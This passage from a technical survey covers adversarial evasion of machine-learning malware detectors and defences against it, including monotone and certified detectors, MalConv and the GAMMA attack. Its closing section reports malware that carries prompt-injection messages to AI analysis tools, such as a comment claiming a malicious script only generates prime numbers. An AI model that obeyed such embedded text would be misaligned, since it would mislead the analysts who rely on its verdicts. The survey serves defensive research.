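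Their data consisted of about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018. With perfect knowledge of the weights, the attack evaded both the SVM and Sec-SVM with every app it managed to build, but some builds failed. When the attacker aimed only to get below the threshold, the transplant tool completed 89.5% of the apps meant for the SVM and 80.4% of those meant for Sec-SVM. When the attacker aimed for a more convincingly benign score, the figures were 85% and 73.3%. The researchers blame the failures on bugs in the tool, and they may well be right. Still, the failures rose with the amount of change required, as Demontis and colleagues had predicted.

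Evading Sec-SVM required changing more features, over 50 on average. But one transplanted piece of code adds many features at once, and most insertions took less than 100 seconds. The bound is mathematically correct, but it counts features, while the attacker's effort depends on how many pieces of code must be transplanted and how long the computation takes. A large increase in the number of features can therefore mean only a small increase in effort.

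The study also found a larger loss of detection with Sec-SVM. Before any attack, the SVM detected 5,330 of the 5,952 malicious test apps (90%), while Sec-SVM detected only 4,108 (69%). Part of the gap came from the researchers' own version of the training algorithm, which found worse solutions, although they checked it with Demontis's team.

A competition in 2025 gives a fairer comparison of the cost. The European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI (ELSA), a research network, organised it with Drebin and Sec-SVM as baselines. Entrants trained on apps from 2017 to 2019 and faced apps from 2020 to 2022, and no detector could wrongly flag more than 1% of benign apps. In the feature-level track, the attacker knew the features and could query the detector without limit, seeing its scores. In the other track the attacker altered real apps without knowing the detector or its features. Pulido-Cortázar,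 Gibert and Manyà (2025), in *DeepTrust*, report these detection rates, including those of their own winning entry:

| Detector | No attack | 25 features changed | 100 features changed | Real apps altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 77.3% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 3.8% |
| Sec-SVM | 75.4% | 15.0% | 5.4% | 11.7% |
| DeepTrust | 78.3% | 43.3% | 19.9% | 77.7% |

Here Sec-SVM lost only two percentage points, close to the original claim, and came second in the feature-level track. It is clearly better than Drebin under attack, but still not good enough.

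DeepTrust passes each app through a sequence of neural networks trained in different ways, and only one of them supplies the final score. An attacker who has fooled one network may have to start again on the next. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues attribute part of DeepTrust's strength to the attacker not knowing which network produced the score. The competition did not include an attacker who knew this, so the last column shows resistance to a single attack made without that knowledge. DeepTrust was not an official entrant in that track.

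### Detectors that added content cannot fool

Sec-SVM makes additions less effective, while a monotone detector, like the one that Chen and colleagues built for PDFs, makes them useless because they can never lower its score. Sec-SVM is linear, so setting the lower limit on every weight to zero would make it monotone. In the three-feature example from the start, the calendar component could then no longer have a weight of −1.2, and adding it would not help the malware evade detection.

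Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) give the general argument in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*. The defender lists the transformations available to the attacker and chooses features that none of them can decrease. If the attacker uses these transformations to turn program P into P′, every feature of P′ is at least as large as that of P. If the classifier's score never falls when features rise, P′ scores at least as high as P, so a detected program stays detected however many of these transformations the attacker applies. By contrast, methods such as randomised smoothing give guarantees only for changes of limited size.

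They also prove a converse, that any robust detector can be rewritten as a monotone classifier applied to suitably processed features. Because the processed feature can simply be the detector's own score, the proof gives a designer no method for finding a monotone classifier that detects malware well.

Their experiments, on Windows programs, show why that matters. They measured accuracy by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a random malicious file scores higher than a random benign one. With 40 features chosen to be hard for attackers to decrease, ordinary boosted decision trees reached 92.3% and monotone ones 76.2%. No attacks evaded the monotone trees and only 1% evaded the ordinary ones, so most of the protection came from the features. With a standard set of several thousand features, the monotone trees reached 92.7% but resisted only 73.5% of attacks, because attackers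 could decrease some of those features and the guarantee no longer applied.

Herzog and colleagues tried to reduce the loss of accuracy on Android. Their detector, MalSets, turns each feature of an app into a list of numbers and keeps only the largest value in each position:

r_j(S) = max of φ_j(s) over all features s in S, and score = b + Σ v_j r_j(S), with every v_j ≥ 0

S is the app's set of features, φ_j(s) is the jth number for feature s, and the v_j are weights. If the largest value in some position is 0.9, adding a thousand features with a value of 0.1 there leaves the maximum at 0.9. But in Drebin's sum, enough small negative weights can cancel any positive one. MalSets also uses every feature, including network addresses and names that first appeared after training, while the Drebin and Sec-SVM models in the study used a fixed list of 10,000.

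The table gives each detector's F1 score, which is high only if the detector catches most malware and most of what it flags is malware. The attack is the perfect-knowledge one. The attacker stops altering an app as soon as it passes the detector, and the altered malware enters the monthly retraining data.

| Detector | F1, no attack | F1, under attack | Detected malware that evades |
|---|---|---|---|
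| Drebin | 30.5% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Sec-SVM | 26.9% | 5.5% | 86% |
| Drebin, no negative weights | 23.6% | 23.6% | 0% |
| MalSets without the guarantee | 48.1% | 36.7% | 25% |
| MalSets | 38.4% | 38.4% | 0% |

MalSets beats Drebin even without an attack, but its F1 score is then a fifth lower than the same design reaches without the guarantee. The score drops because a monotone detector cannot treat any feature as evidence that an app is benign. If a benign app contains every feature of a malicious one, it must score at least as high. Herzog and colleagues found this problem for 32% of the malware with the 10,000-feature list and for 3% when the detector used all the features. Whether the guarantee is worth this loss depends on how common such attacks are, because the two versions of MalSets perform almost equally under this attack, but the version without the guarantee does much better when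 there is no attack.

The guarantee does not cover removing features. Herzog and colleagues leave removal out of scope but accept that it is feasible, citing Demontis's paper and *DroidBreaker*, a 2026 study of attacks with working apps by Christian Scano, Biggio and others. Encrypting a network address to hide it, for example, removes a feature, which may lower a monotone detector's score. An attacker could also start from a benign app and insert only the few essential malicious parts. The guarantee would protect the verdict on that app against further additions only if the detector had already flagged it. *Intriguing Properties* proposes this attack as a future test of monotone detectors.

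## Experiments on executable files: deep networks that read raw bytes

The PDF, Flash and Android detectors all relied on features that people had chosen, and many of the attacks worked because some of those features were easy to change. Deep learning seemed to avoid this weakness, because a neural network could take in the whole file and learn useful features itself. Biggio and his colleagues tested this idea on Windows programs, using attacks that produced working files.

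### MalConv

Edward Raff and colleagues published MalConv in 2017. It is a convolutional neural network, so it applies the same small pattern detectors, called filters, all along its input. It takes roughly the first two million bytes of a program, pads shorter files to that length, and outputs the probability that the program is malicious. It flags the program if that probability is at least 0.5.

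A byte is a number from 0 to 255, but in a program these numbers act more like labels than quantities. Byte 65 isn't necessarily more similar to byte 66 than to byte 200. MalConv therefore converts each byte into a list of eight numbers, called an embedding, which it learns during training. It then splits the file into windows of 500 bytes and applies 128 filters to every window. For each filter, it keeps only the strongest response anywhere in the file, then calculates the probability from those 128 values.

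Researchers hoped that a deep network reading raw bytes would learn the structure of a program unaided, for example whether a byte is part of the code or only points to it. In *Adversarial Malware Binaries*, Kolosnjaji, Demontis, Biggio and colleagues (2018) tested whether what such a network learns is any harder for an attacker to change.

### Bytes after the end of the program

A Windows program begins with headers that the operating system uses to find each section of code and data. Windows never uses bytes added after the last section, so they don't change the program's behaviour, but MalConv still reads them. Because MalConv's input is the file itself, an attacker doesn't have to convert a feature vector back into a file, which was the difficult step for PDFs and Android apps.

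The attack solves the same kind of optimisation problem as the 2013 attack on PDF detectors, with MalConv's output as the score and the number of added bytes as the budget. The team again used the gradient, but could only calculate it for the embeddings, because bytes can't change in tiny steps and the lookup table that converts them to embeddings has no gradient. The team worked out which changes to the embeddings would lower the score, then used that to choose among the possible byte values. This is an approximation, so the attack can miss byte values that would have worked.

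The team collected 9,195 malicious and 4,000 benign files. They trained MalConv on half and tested it on the other half, averaging the results over three random splits. They attacked 200 malicious test files, and 60% evaded the network with 10,000 added bytes. Adding random bytes had little effect. In one successful case that the team examined, the attack repeatedly used a small group of byte values.

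Kolosnjaji and colleagues describe the change as less than 1% of the bytes, but they count the network's whole input of about a million bytes, including padding. For a malicious file of 100,000 bytes, the addition is 10% of the file's size.

The detector was also weak before the attack. Its precision (the share of flagged files that were malicious) averaged 92.83%, and it caught 84.68% of the malware. With this mix of files, those figures imply that it wrongly flagged roughly 15% of benign files, far more than the usual 1% in this research. Results also varied widely between splits, with a standard deviation of almost 12 percentage points for the share of malware caught. The team acknowledged that their small dataset and an input half as long as the original MalConv's may have made evasion easier. They could attack only files short enough to leave room for the extra bytes.

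However, the end of the file was a poor place to attack. The gradient was much larger for the first bytes, so the team expected changes there to be more effective, though those changes are harder to make without breaking the program.

### The effect of more training data

In *Exploring Adversarial Examples in Malware Detection*, Suciu, Coull and Johns (2018) tested whether the attack depended on the small dataset. They compared three versions of MalConv: one trained on 8,598 files, to match the earlier 2018 study; one on 900,000 files from EMBER, a public collection of Windows programs; and one on 12.5 million files, many from the security company FireEye, where two of the researchers worked. They attacked 400 malicious files that each version had detected.

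They could not reproduce the 2018 result. None of the files they altered with their version of that attack evaded detection. They noticed that some bytes kept cycling through the same values, perhaps because the attack updates every byte in each round. Their MalConv also marked padding with a special symbol, whereas the 2018 team had used zeros.

Other attacks did work. The table shows how many files evaded detection with 10,000 bytes added. The one-step attack calculates the gradient once and changes all the added bytes together.

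| Training files | Random bytes | Bytes copied from benign files | One-step gradient attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,598 | 0% | 9% | 1% |
| 900,000 | 0% | 2% | 33% |
| 12.5 million | 0% | 1% | 71% |

The small dataset made copied bytes look more useful to an attacker than they are against a well-trained network, and it almost completely hid the effectiveness of the one-step attack. Suciu and colleagues suggest that a network trained on more files learns more about sequences of bytes, which makes a single gradient calculation more informative. They didn't test this explanation, but their results show that more data alone would not make MalConv safe.

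They also identified a weakness in MalConv's design. The network keeps only each filter's strongest response, regardless of where in the file it occurs, so a stronger response to added bytes can replace the response to the original program.

Suciu and colleagues took the files that had evaded MalConv and tried them on a version trained on different data. At most 2 in 400 evaded that version too. Attacks developed on surrogate models had worked far better against the PDF detectors. However, Suciu and colleagues tested only one-step attacks this way, and stronger ones may transfer better.

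### What the network had learned

Kolosnjaji and colleagues argued that a network can't be expected to learn the traits of malware that are hard to change unless its designers provide suitable training examples or build in information about which bytes an attacker can alter. Their experiment alone could not establish this general claim, since it showed only that one network failed.

Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Vulnerabilities of Deep Learning to Adversarial Malware Binaries*, looked at what MalConv had learned instead. They used a version that others had trained on EMBER, and a method called integrated gradients, which divides a network's score among its inputs:

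IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here x is the file and x′ is a neutral baseline, in this case an empty file. For each input, the formula adds up how much that input changes the score along a gradual path from the baseline to the file. The contributions of all the inputs add up to the difference between the file's score and the baseline's score.

The code section strongly influenced MalConv's score, but the headers influenced it more. The network even gave weight to the DOS header, a remnant of Microsoft's old operating system. Modern Windows uses only two values in it, and the rest has nothing to do with whether a program is harmful.

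The team then changed 58 bytes in the DOS header of each of 60 malicious programs, and 52 of the programs evaded MalConv. They chose the byte values by the same rule as in the 2018 attack, so the rule can work against a network trained on far more data, at least near the start of a file. The sample was small, and a defender could block this attack by replacing the header with a standard one. But the result supports the claim about design, because the network had not learned to ignore bytes that a programmer would have known to ignore.

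### Attacks that need only the detector's answers

These attacks all required the network's weights. Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues (2020), in *Functionality-preserving Black-box Optimization of Adversarial Windows Malware*, assumed an attacker who can only submit files and see the result. Their attack, GAMMA, inserts material from benign programs that never runs, and solves

minimise f(x ⊕ s) + λC(s), using at most T queries

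The list s gives the fraction of each piece of benign material to insert, and x ⊕ s is the resulting program. C(s) is the number of bytes added, and λ sets how strongly the attack avoids large additions. The attack searches with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and varies the best candidates, so it also works on detectors that have no gradient.

The team attacked MalConv and a detector that uses boosted decision trees and 2,381 features chosen by experts. After 500 queries per file, with almost no penalty on added size, MalConv detected 4% of the altered malware and the decision trees detected 14%. The results changed little when the team could see only a detector's verdict and not its score. These attacks added about a megabyte per file, roughly a hundred times as much as in 2018. With the strongest penalty, the additions shrank to about 360 kilobytes, and the detection rates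 rose to 39% for MalConv and 57% for the decision trees.

Next, the team submitted 200 malicious files to VirusTotal, a website that scans files with about 70 antivirus engines. They had prepared the files to evade the decision trees and knew nothing about the commercial products. On average, 46.6 engines detected the original files, 40.8 detected them after random bytes were added, and 34.5 detected them after GAMMA. The effect differed greatly between products. Among nine well-known products, the detection rate fell from 93.5% to 30.5% for one and only from 83.5% to 73% for another.

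Laboratory attacks can carry over to commercial engines, but random bytes accounted for roughly half of this loss, and about 34 engines still caught the average altered file. GAMMA also leaves a program's behaviour unchanged, so Demetrio and colleagues accept that it would not work against systems that judge programs by running them.

### Certified detection

Monotone detectors guarantee that added features can't help an attacker. Randomised smoothing offers a different guarantee and works with networks that read raw bytes. The detector makes many randomly altered copies of a file, classifies each one, and uses the majority label. A small change to the file can't shift the majority much, but the guarantee covers only very small changes. *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (Gibert, Le and colleagues, 2024) cites a version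 that guarantees 91% accuracy against changes of up to 128 bytes, but attackers typically add thousands.

Gibert's team, which included Demetrio and Biggio, removed the randomness. Their detector cuts the file into chunks of equal size, classifies each chunk separately, and takes a majority vote. An attacker who inserts one block of bytes can affect only the chunks that the block touches. If p is the length of the block and z the length of a chunk, the block touches at most

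Δ = ⌈p/z⌉ + 1

chunks, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The verdict "malicious" is certain to survive an insertion if

n_m ≥ n_b + Δ

where n_m and n_b are the numbers of chunks classified as malicious and benign. If the attacker overwrites existing bytes, the margin has to be 2Δ, because each affected chunk can both remove a malicious vote and add a benign one. The detector first pads every section to a whole number of chunks, so that inserting content in one place doesn't shift all the chunks after it.

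As an invented example, suppose a file has 100 chunks of 512 bytes, 80 classified as malicious and 20 as benign. Inserting 20,000 bytes gives Δ = 41, which is less than the margin of 60, so no insertion of that size can change the verdict. Overwriting 20,000 bytes requires a margin of 82, so the detector can't guarantee the verdict.

On ordinary files, the chunk version of MalConv was 96.1% accurate, compared with 97.0% for the original. The chunk version's certified accuracy, the share of test files it classified correctly with a guarantee, was 94.9% for insertions 10% as long as the file and 85.6% for insertions 50% as long. Under an attack that combined several techniques, it detected 85.2% of the malware, while the original detected 33%. The gain was smaller for a newer version of MalConv, which detected 81% under the same attack without the defence and 83% with it.

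A certificate guarantees only that a verdict will not change, so a certified verdict can still be wrong. Certified accuracy falls to zero once the inserted content is as long as the original file, and Gibert and colleagues confirmed that detection drops sharply in practice at that size. GAMMA's larger additions would reach this limit for many files. Each separate block also reduces the margin, so the guarantee offers little protection against tools that rewrite code throughout a program.

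### Detectors compared in 2026

Proactive design depends on simulated attacks, and in 2022 Demetrio and colleagues called for standard tools to run them, like the ones software engineers use to test code. *EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Biggio, Demetrio and Roli, provides a standard test of this kind for 30 Windows detectors. The team trained every detector on the same roughly 600,000 files from 2017 or earlier, and also tested them on files from 2019 to 2022.

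To measure robustness, they altered 5,000 malicious files with GAMMA and two other attacks, then calculated the area under each detector's security evaluation curve, with the attack budget measured in bytes. A score of 1 means the detector caught every altered file at every budget. The table shows some of the results. Its times are converted from the benchmark's speed scores and are for an ordinary processor.

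| Detector | F1, files up to 2017 | F1, files from 2019–2022 | Robustness score | Seconds per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees with expert features | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.14 |
| BBDnn | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.02 |
| BBDnn, voting by chunks | 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.01 |
| MalConv | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| MalConv, voting by chunks | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| MalConv, random deletions | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.14 | 1.7 |

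MalConv matches the decision trees on files like those in its training data but, apart from speed, does much worse on everything else. This fits the 2018 claim that designers have to supply knowledge that a network won't find by itself. BBDnn also reads raw bytes and is almost as robust as the trees. This may not count against the claim, because BBDnn reads only the first 100 kilobytes or so of a file, and much of the inserted content probably falls outside that range.

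The decision trees' high score is hard to reconcile with the 2020 study, in which GAMMA reduced detection by a similar detector to 14%. The difference may be partly because EXE-Bench also tests each detector on files prepared to evade the other detectors, which are easier to catch. The two studies also used different training files and different benign material.

Voting by chunks lowered MalConv's robustness in EXE-Bench, although it had helped in the 2024 study. The results are compatible because EXE-Bench includes insertions of several megabytes, well beyond what the certificates cover. It also gives 32,768 bytes as an example of a chunk size, compared with 512 to 4,096 in the 2024 study, and larger chunks leave an attacker fewer votes to overturn. Ponte and colleagues found it impractical to attack the smoothed detectors directly and used only files prepared against other detectors, so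 the true scores are probably even lower.

Commercial antivirus products combine several detectors. The same group, with Biggio and Roli, built a three-stage system in *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues, 2026). The first stage compares files with signatures, which are known patterns of malicious code. The second applies decision trees to features designed by experts, and the third runs the program in an emulator and classifies its behaviour. Extracting the features takes about 0.26 seconds per file, and emulation takes about 8.1 seconds.

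In the standard version, every file that the first two stages don't flag goes to the emulator, and processing takes at least 4 seconds per file on average. Faster versions accept the decision trees' classification whenever its confidence is high, and take about a tenth as long. The version quickest to train still caught about 96% of malware at a false positive rate of about 1%.

The team then altered 700 malicious files with GAMMA and by adding bytes at the end, varying how much the attacker knew. The standard version was the most robust overall. Compared with it, a faster version with a moderate confidence threshold lost less than 10% of detection on average. If the threshold is too loose, an attacker who fools the decision trees defeats the whole system.

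Much of the protection depended on keeping the signatures secret. They stopped about 75% of the attacks on the standard version when the attacker didn't know them, and about 25% when the attacker did. The emulator contributed little, even though these attacks don't change a program's behaviour, because classifying behaviour is less accurate to begin with. The emulator stage stopped almost nothing in the version whose behaviour classifier had the least training data. Files that got past the first two stages also slowed the system down, since each had to go through the emulator.

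These results are probably optimistic. The team prepared its attacks against the early stages or a surrogate, not the complete system, because optimising against the complete system would have meant waiting for the emulator at every step. It also didn't try to disguise the malware's behaviour.

### Real attackers

*Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026), a report from the security company Cisco Talos, describes 84 malware samples from January 2025 to July 2026 that contain plain-language messages to AI analysis tools, such as a comment claiming that a malicious script only generates prime numbers. The best of these techniques swayed the analysis in about 35% of test runs. Like the laboratory attacks, they add content meant to change a verdict without changing what the program does, but they use written instructions for language models instead of bytes optimised against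 a detector's score.
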